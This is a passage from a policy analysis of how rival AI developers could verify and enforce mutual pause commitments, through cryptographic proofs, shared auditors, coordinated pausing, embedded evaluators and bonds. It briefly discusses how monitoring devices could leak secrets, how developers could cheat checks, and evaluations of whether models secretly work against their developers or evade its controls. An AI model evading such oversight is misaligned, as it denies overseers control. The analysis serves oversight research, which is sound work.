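In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the later article in Nature, suggests that similar methods could compare other confidential data without measuring it first. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a subsequent demonstration with physical objects. The inspector still needs another reason to believe the reference warhead is genuine, since two identical fakes would pass.

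### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

AI computations are already mathematical, so developers can prove facts about them without physical instruments such as neutron detectors. A developer can commit to a model's weights and then prove a statement about what they produce without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove an answer came from the committed model, and others that prove each step of training or fine-tuning. Some prove only a particular property of the training, such as that the developer added a declared amount of noise to protect private data.

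The main obstacle is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports tests in which zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. If a service handled a million such runs a day, proving them all would take about 4,500 machines running continuously. Proving a random one in a thousand would take about five.

Training is harder to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider the full training of a large language model too computationally demanding to prove, so they instead prove how well a finished model performs on text an auditor chooses. This took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the paper covered.

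That kind of proof suits a developer that wants to show how good a model is. In a pause, though, a developer may have to show that it has no model above a certain level, and it could cheat by committing to a model weaker than its best. The proof also doesn't show how much computing power the training used. As of 2026, zero-knowledge methods can check some claims about declared models of moderate size, but not a whole frontier training run.

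### Equipment that both sides must trust

Checks on physical objects also need instruments. According to Glaser and colleagues, the host needs assurance that an instrument won't leak secrets (certification), and the inspector needs assurance that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine (authentication). The host usually keeps the instrument before use and could tamper with it. After the instrument has recorded secrets, the host won't want the inspector to take it away for examination.

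Earlier designs relied on an information barrier, which processes the secret measurements internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector then has to trust everything between the sensor and the light. In the warhead protocol, the detectors never hold a readable image of the warhead, so both sides can examine the results.

For AI, Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both parties physically secure, along with tamper-proof enclosures. The parties could compare scans of a finished chip with its published design to check for backdoors hidden by a supplier. MIRI's catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In Cankaya's proposal, each party brings its own computer, so they don't need a chip that both trust, but both must still trust that the room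 is isolated.

Restricting what a device can send out limits the damage if someone has compromised it. A device that can only answer yes or no releases at most one bit per check, apart from anything it signals through timing. At a million checks a day, copying 200 gigabytes of weights this way would take more than 4,000 years, but a ten-kilobyte description of a training method could leak in about two hours. The parties could prevent this by releasing one combined verdict a week, but then a genuine alarm might take a week to reach them.

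### Disclosing only if the other side does

Both sides of a linked commitment may have secrets, and each can make its disclosure depend on what the other does. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 10. Country 2 would win with 80% probability if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, but country 1 doesn't know which it is. War is therefore worth 70 to a strong country 2 and 30 to a weak one.

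If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers 30, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 1 then gets 10 on average and country 2 gets 70, although both would have preferred a split of 25 and 75. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If country 1 attacked that point and caused damage worth 20, country 2 would be left with 55 after receiving 75. That is less than the 70 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

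DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with commitment devices that also control what each side discloses. Country 2's device reveals the country's strength only if country 1's device commits to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 has secrets too, each device can also require the other to disclose. Their result extends the commitment folk theorem described earlier to players with secrets.

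DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no existing institution or AI system is transparent enough, or can commit strongly enough, to use the full scheme. They suggest that AI agents might one day place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only their decisions, though both sides would have to trust the box.

Two developers could use hash commitments for a cruder version. Each would publish the fingerprint of a list of its data centres, and they would then take turns revealing one entry at a time. If one stopped, the other would stop too, having revealed at most one more site. Neither could change its list in response to what it learned, though either list might be incomplete. This approach suits secrets that can be divided into small parts. It is less suited to training methods, because a method may be a single idea, and the developer that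 reveals its idea first would have nothing left to withhold if the other stopped.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

Even a fair exchange of information can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a powerful technology. Each has a given level of capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The better performer is more likely to win, but a winner that neglected safety may cause a disaster that harms both.

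States compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but both cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. Whether this knowledge reduces risk overall depends on how decisive a small lead is. In one example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when the model's measure of decisiveness is below 6, and riskier when it is above 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

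In the extreme case, any lead guarantees victory. With public information, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins is then

*s* = Δ / *η*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead in capability and *η* is how much it would lose if its rival won safely instead. If *η* is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets it be completely safe, but with a lead of 0.09 it chooses a safety level of only 10%.

Both problems arose during the Cold War. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States how advanced the Soviet Union was and set off the space race. In the same period, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States hurried to build more missiles because it believed it was behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use only one case for each combination of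 public or private information and a large or small gap, so the cases illustrate their model more than they test it.

The model describes a race without an agreement, so it is not an argument against verifying a pause. But rival AI developers are often only months apart, and they will still know what inspectors revealed if the pause collapses. Confirming that each developer is below an agreed limit may be safer than publishing its test scores or computing totals. Limiting disclosure is harder when a promise depends on the gap between developers. If a leader promises to pause only while it is six months ahead, anyone who learns that this condition has failed also learns that the race is close.

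## Auditors and evaluators who report to more than one side

Suppose developers A and B admit the same inspector, who examines their training records and tells each company only whether the other is under an agreed limit. Neither learns how far below the limit its rival is, so the inspection does not reveal that the race is close. The inspector is an intermediary, a third party that inspects one or more parties and reports findings the others can rely on.

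An intermediary also gives both sides the same information, which avoids the problem with private alarms described earlier.

Rivals can sometimes check each other without an intermediary. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. But they tested only publicly released models. A pause mostly concerns unreleased models, which a developer is unlikely to show a competitor.

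An evaluator may also need to keep secrets from the company. A developer that knew the questions in a test for dangerous capabilities could train its model to fail them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who describe an evaluation in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect this protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

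### From access to response

What an intermediary learns about one developer affects another only after five steps:

1. Access: the developer lets the evaluator see the relevant systems, records and staff.
2. Finding: the evaluator recognises a breach or a danger in what it sees.
3. Disclosure: the evaluator's contract allows it to tell someone outside the company.
4. Notice: the finding reaches the other parties in time for them to act.
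5. Response: the other parties do what they promised, such as pausing too or ending the deal.

A weakness in any of the first four steps lowers the detection probability for everyone who relies on the intermediary. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the other parties learn of only 41% of breaches. At 90%, they learn of 66%. Deterrence required a detection probability of 53% in the earlier example, which had a 5% false alarm rate and a gain from cheating of three times the value of cooperation. An excellent evaluator with a restrictive contract may therefore be no more useful to a rival than a poor evaluator.

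### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to respond together when one of them discovers a dangerous model. It also has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
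3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. The others strengthen their own safeguards where appropriate.
5. Developers resume work only once they reach an agreed safety threshold.

The pause covers training, fine-tuning, deployment and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop the research itself. Developers also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They could not do this if anyone could download those models, so participants should not release frontier models openly.

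This pause begins only when a test finds a danger, unlike a general moratorium. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The paper does not specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. A pause is burdensome, which is a reason to set the threshold high, but a high threshold may let a dangerous model through. Linking the developers makes testing mistakes more disruptive, because one developer's wrongful failure makes all of them pause. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a round of tests, there is almost a 10% chance that all five will have to pause because of a mistake.

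The word "similar" is another problem, because when B's model fails, A can argue that its own model is different enough to continue. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but leave the definition to later research.

They describe four versions of the scheme:

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
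|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Developers or a third party | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| How other developers find out | Published results | The developer tells them | The auditor tells them | The regulator tells them |
| Who enforces the pause | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Auditor | Regulator |
| Who decides when to resume | Each developer | The developers together | Auditor | Regulator |

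Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three options. Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign one contract and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. A developer could still pay the penalty and carry on. A legal requirement would solve that problem, but Alaga and Schuett think lawmakers are less likely to impose one than developers are to sign a contract.

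Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and its access to the models would let it monitor compliance to some extent. Developers might still hesitate to give one auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars. Some tests are also dangerous, because the evaluator has to draw out the behaviour it is looking for.

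### How separate contracts link rivals

In the mutual auditor version, A and B each sign a contract with the auditor but none with each other. Each developer agrees to the following terms:

- The auditor may test all the frontier models that the developer builds.
- The developer pauses if one of its own models fails.
- The auditor may tell the other participants about the failure.
- The developer pauses if the auditor tells it that another participant's model has failed.
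- The developer resumes only with the auditor's permission.

If B's model fails the auditor's evaluation, the auditor tells B and then A, and each developer's contract with the auditor requires it to pause. A's conduct therefore depends on what happens at B, even though A hasn't seen B's model or promised B anything. Five developers need only five such contracts, whereas a separate contract between every pair would take ten. Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party might also avoid some antitrust concerns.

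These terms require A to pause when B fails a test, even if B ignores the notice and keeps training. A would still need the auditor's permission to resume, and it may have no claim against B, because B made its promise to the auditor, not to A. Before signing, A would probably want the auditor to agree to check that B has paused, and to release A if B hasn't. The contracts could also take effect only once enough developers have signed, like the threshold pledges described earlier, with the auditor serving as the registry.

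Alaga and Schuett also consider using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum could make the promise to pause a condition of membership and pass on notices without testing anything itself. In another variation, each developer has its own auditor. This offers more choice and may uncover more kinds of failure, but the auditors would have to agree on what counts as a failure. A developer that had fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

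In 2023, ARC Evals, now the nonprofit METR, seemed to be the only organisation able to serve as a mutual auditor. By November 2026, METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave them a shared evaluator. But neither developer had announced contract terms that would make it pause when the other's model failed an evaluation.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In his September essay, Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and pledged to give them ongoing access.

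METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details if the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

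METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

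Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio could find a serious problem and still need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

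### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, describes assignments that differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
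| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

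Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. METR's access to the selected run includes intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's broader description of what assessors may receive, including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible.

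Apollo's publication rules are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

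### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
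2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The signatories first set dates for these steps at a White House meeting on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

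Under the Accord, each company makes the same commitments regardless of what the others do, so the commitments aren't linked. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work, not how fast the company is advancing, so a developer could pass every audit while training larger models as quickly as it can.

The Accord also neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices. If they used those meetings to set common tests and agree to notify one another of failures, the Accord could come closer to coordinated pausing with several auditors.

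### Whether a rival could rely on the findings

A rival deciding whether to stay in a pause needs answers to questions that these evaluators may not have the task, or the freedom, to answer. Judging from the announced terms, the prospects look like this:

| What the rival wants to know | From METR at Anthropic | From OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company started a training run it promised to delay? | Probably | Not part of any assessor's task |
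| Has a model shown a dangerous capability? | Probably, as a finding about risk | Only if it emerges from the work on alignment |
| Have models tried to evade the company's control? | Probably, as a finding about incidents | Partly, through Apollo and METR |
| How much computing power has the company used? | Possibly, but Anthropic may redact the figure | Not part of any assessor's task |

The delay that Amodei announced in November, described in the first section, shows how the Anthropic arrangement might work. METR's team can probably see when training starts, and it is free to publish findings about the company's practices. A rival could therefore promise to hold back its own training run as long as METR confirmed each month that Anthropic's had not begun. If a month passed without confirmation, the rival would be released from its promise. This would be better than waiting for METR to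 report a breach, because the rival would not have to guess why METR was silent. METR would have to agree to publish every month, because the current arrangement allows it to publish but does not require it to.

Computing power is harder to report on because Anthropic, according to Clubic, treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. The parties could agree in advance on a sentence for METR to publish, such as "the company remained below the limit", which would reveal no totals. METR would still need enough access to information about Anthropic's computing, including any it rented elsewhere, to know that the sentence was true.

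OpenAI's agreements would be less useful to a rival. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A rival could make a narrower promise based on Apollo's work, such as limiting internal use of its own models if Apollo finds that OpenAI's have not attempted subversion. But Apollo's engagement lasts four months, and frontier developers are often only a few months apart. By the time the rival read a bad report, OpenAI might already have gained the advantage the promise was meant to prevent.

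If OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's statement and Apollo reported the refusal, a rival might reasonably become more suspicious. But the rival could not treat every refusal as a breach, because OpenAI might be protecting a harmless secret.

Having METR at both companies is of limited help. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team produces. If the same barrier applies to METR's assessors at OpenAI, they cannot exchange findings with the embedded team or privately warn one company about the other. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, but OpenAI learns only what METR publishes. A contract could let METR pass one kind of message through the barrier, such as notice that a model had failed an agreed test, and nothing else.

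### Why the access falls short of an employee's

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Critics say the November agreements do not fulfil that pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow tasks, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list.

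Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but some of the article's evidence comes from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

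Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already promised more. Mowshowitz reports that the stated grounds for the dismissals involved sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

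OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, which promises independent assessments but not employee-like access.

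Anthropic has gone further, but it also keeps some secrets from its evaluators, including the architecture of its models. Clubic explains that this is partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Any shared auditor faces this difficulty, because the organisation that could best link two developers is also the one through which their secrets could most easily leak. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the companies together, likewise attributes evaluators' limited access to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, and accepts that this can be a problem even for well-meaning developers.

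Evaluators would need more people as well as more access. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, they spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Until evaluators can check such work reliably, a clean report on thousands of internal AI agents should raise a rival's confidence only modestly.

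### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents they receive.

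The more important difference is that a regulator sends the bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A rival has less reason to trust an evaluator that the inspected company chose and could decline to invite back. The Accord also leaves the choice with the companies. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports this because it gives companies flexibility and avoids the problems of government licensing.

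Payment can create the same pressure. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and thinks there is a 40% chance it will lose the contract if it publishes a damaging report. Publishing then costs the auditor an average of $2 million a year. Developers could remove most of this pressure by paying auditors through a common fund, so that no single company could cut off payment to an auditor it disliked.

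Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clearly independent, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival would have little reason to base a pause on it.

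Amodei proposed in November that US law require embedded evaluators. A law could also have the government appoint the evaluators instead of the companies, as it does with bank examiners. That would help American developers trust one another's evaluators, but a Chinese developer would have no obvious reason to trust someone appointed by the US government.

Rivals could instead appoint the auditor jointly or give each side a veto over the other's choice. Each side has good reason to want the other's auditor to be strict. But a developer that is behind might prefer an auditor that raises too many alarms, for the reason Alaga and Schuett give. The parties would therefore need to agree on the tests and thresholds before choosing the auditor.

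## Making the promise costly to break

An auditor can report that B has broken its promise, but the report alone costs B nothing. A binding device supplies the cost. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Binding device | Who imposes the cost | What sets it off | How a party can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff, investors, voters | Public news of a broken promise | Rewrite the promise and explain why |
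| Costly unilateral action | The party itself | Nothing, because it pays in advance | Stop, though it cannot recover what it gave up |
| Contract | A court or arbitrator | Proof of a breach | Pay damages, or agree with the others to end it |
| Forfeitable bond | Whoever holds the money | A finding named in the bond agreement | Leave when the term ends, or get a court to block payment |
| Statute | A regulator or court | Evidence gathered with legal powers | Lobby for repeal or weak enforcement |
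| Hardware lock | The chip | The chip's own record of its work | Tamper with it, or use chips without a lock |

The order is approximate, since a law with a small fine may deter less than a large bond.

### Reputation and the record of company promises

Reputation protects a promise only if people notice when a company breaks it and then act, for example by refusing a job there. Amodei thinks such pressure is strong. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may give that reason mainly to fit in.

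AI companies also write many of their safety promises intending to revise them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defends this by comparing early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, finds faults in and improves. This may be a good way to learn about risk, but a rival deciding whether to stop training needs to know that the promise will still exist in six months.

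Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pause pledge in February 2026, and no contract prevented it. The reversal may have hurt the company's reputation, but it did not keep investors away. Nine months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

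OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI judges whether the other project is value-aligned, so it could always decide that no rival qualifies.

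### Clauses that loosen and clauses that tighten

These promises differ in what the company does by default and in what changes it:

| Promise | Default | What changes the default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Pause if models outrun safeguards | Nothing a rival does |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Keep its safeguards | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
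| OpenAI's charter | Compete | A safety-conscious rival gets close to the goal first |
| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Keep developing | Rivals verifiably slow down or pause |

The clause in OpenAI's framework loosens a duty when a rival defects. Anthropic's June statement tightens one when rivals cooperate.

The difference matters most when evidence is poor. If A cannot tell what B is doing, a loosening clause keeps A restrained because A cannot show that B has defected, while a tightening clause leaves A racing because A cannot show that B has stopped. Loosening clauses therefore preserve restraint better under weak verification, but they expose A to a rival that cheats without getting caught.

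A linked commitment needs two kinds of clause, one to start the duty when enough others join and one to free a party from it when the others cheat. Both give the least careful developer a lot of influence. If five developers may each match the weakest safeguards among them, one reckless release can lower standards at all five. If each waits until all the others have stopped, the same developer can prevent a pause from starting. OpenAI's 2025 framework has only the clause that frees a party, and Anthropic's June statement spells out only the one that starts the duty.

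### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

A company can make its intentions more believable by giving something up before its rivals do. Suppose a developer that sincerely wants to slow down loses only 1 unit of value from a delay, because it values the extra safety work, while a developer that intends to race loses 4. If being believed is worth 2 units to either developer, only the sincere one delays, so rivals can infer from a delay that the developer is sincere. If both kinds of developer would lose less than 2, both delay and rivals learn nothing.

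Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is a test of this. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). He said no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

A six-week delay may be a considerable sacrifice. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic may now lose as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks then. Anthropic also warned investors in its stock prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

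Other evidence suggests a smaller cost. Tech Trenches points out that the October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so it was not a new sacrifice in November. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not stop its other releases. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors evidently did not treat it as a disaster. The rise is weak evidence, though, because the stock joined a set of global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it.

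Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Neither measure is a linked commitment, because neither depends on what competitors do. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests how much further Anthropic would go if its competitors had to follow the same rule.

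### Contracts and bonds

Under a contract, a party that breaks its promise owes the injured party money. The injured party has to prove the breach, which is harder than suspecting it. If monitoring detects half of all breaches but lawyers can prove only half of those, a cheater faces only a 25% chance of having to pay, which weakens deterrence. US courts also generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that greatly exceeds a reasonable estimate of the injured party's loss. But the penalty needed to deter a breach depends on what the cheater gains, which may be much more than any loss a rival could document.

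A bond avoids some of the delay because the party hands over money in advance. Suppose a developer deposits an amount *B* with a neutral holder and loses it if an alarm goes off. As before, *p* is the detection probability, *q* the false alarm rate and *g* the gain from a secret breach.

- If it complies, it expects to lose *qB*.
- If it cheats, it gains *g* and expects to lose *pB*.

Complying is at least as good when −*qB* ≥ *g* − *pB*. Rearranging gives (*p* − *q*)*B* ≥ *g*, so the smallest bond that deters a breach is

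*B* = *g* / (*p* − *q*).

If *g* is $1 billion, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05, the bond is $1 billion / 0.45, or about $2.2 billion. An honest developer expects to lose 5% of that, about $111 million, to false alarms in each period. If periods are monthly and the developer posts a new bond after every forfeit, the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year.

Better detection lowers both figures. The table keeps *g* at $1 billion and the false alarm rate at 5%:

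| Detection probability | Bond needed | Honest party's expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $6.7 billion | $333 million |
| 50% | $2.2 billion | $111 million |
| 90% | $1.2 billion | $59 million |

The parties can reduce an honest developer's expected loss by investigating alarms before anyone forfeits money. Suppose an investigation clears 80% of wrongly accused developers and 10% of accused cheaters. Then *q* falls to 1% and *p* to 45%. The bond rises slightly, to $2.27 billion, but an honest developer's expected loss falls to $23 million.

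If forfeited bonds go to the other developers, honest parties get back on average what they lose, provided they all face the same risks. But each developer then profits from an alarm about a rival and may try to cause one. Paying the money to a charity or a public fund removes that temptation but leaves honest parties with the loss.

A bond can be much smaller if it only has to supplement the value of continued cooperation. In the earlier example, where a breach gained 3, each period of cooperation was worth 1 and the discount factor was 0.9, a check with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05 fell just short of deterring a breach. If an alarm ends the deal and also costs the developer its bond, complying pays when

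(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *dV*) ≥ *g*,

where *V* is now (1 − *qB*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)), because an honest party sometimes loses the bond. The smallest sufficient bond is 0.67, or two thirds of the value of one period's cooperation. A bond that had to do all the work would need to be 6.7, ten times as much.

Bonds stop being practical when the prize is very large. If secretly winning the race were worth $100 billion, the same error rates would require a bond of $222 billion, far more than Anthropic raised in its record stock offering. If a developer believed that winning would make money irrelevant, no bond would deter it.

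### Penalties for those who sign

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) ask whether to penalize every developer that takes risks or only those that promised not to. They use an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy strategies that have done well.

A simplified version shows the problem. Two developers race for a prize. A safe one works at speed 1. An unsafe one works at speed *s* but has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize matters far more than anything else, their earnings per unit of time, as a share of the prize, are:

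| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | *s*(1 − *r*) | *s*(1 − *r*)/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a developer facing a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe earns more by working safely only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *r* is between the two thresholds, developers tend to race although both would be better off working safely.

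Penalising all risky work helps in that middle range, but below 33% it slows developers down when speed would benefit them. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment, and penalise only those that sign and then break it. Throughout the short race they modelled, these voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes, whether the sanctions came from other developers or from an institution.

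This supports attaching a penalty to a voluntary promise, but the simplified version can label an outcome "beneficial" without counting harm to the public. A disaster only wipes out the unsafe developer's gains, so even a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Evolutionary models also suit large populations that can learn from many races, while a handful of frontier developers may have only one race to learn from.

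### Statutes

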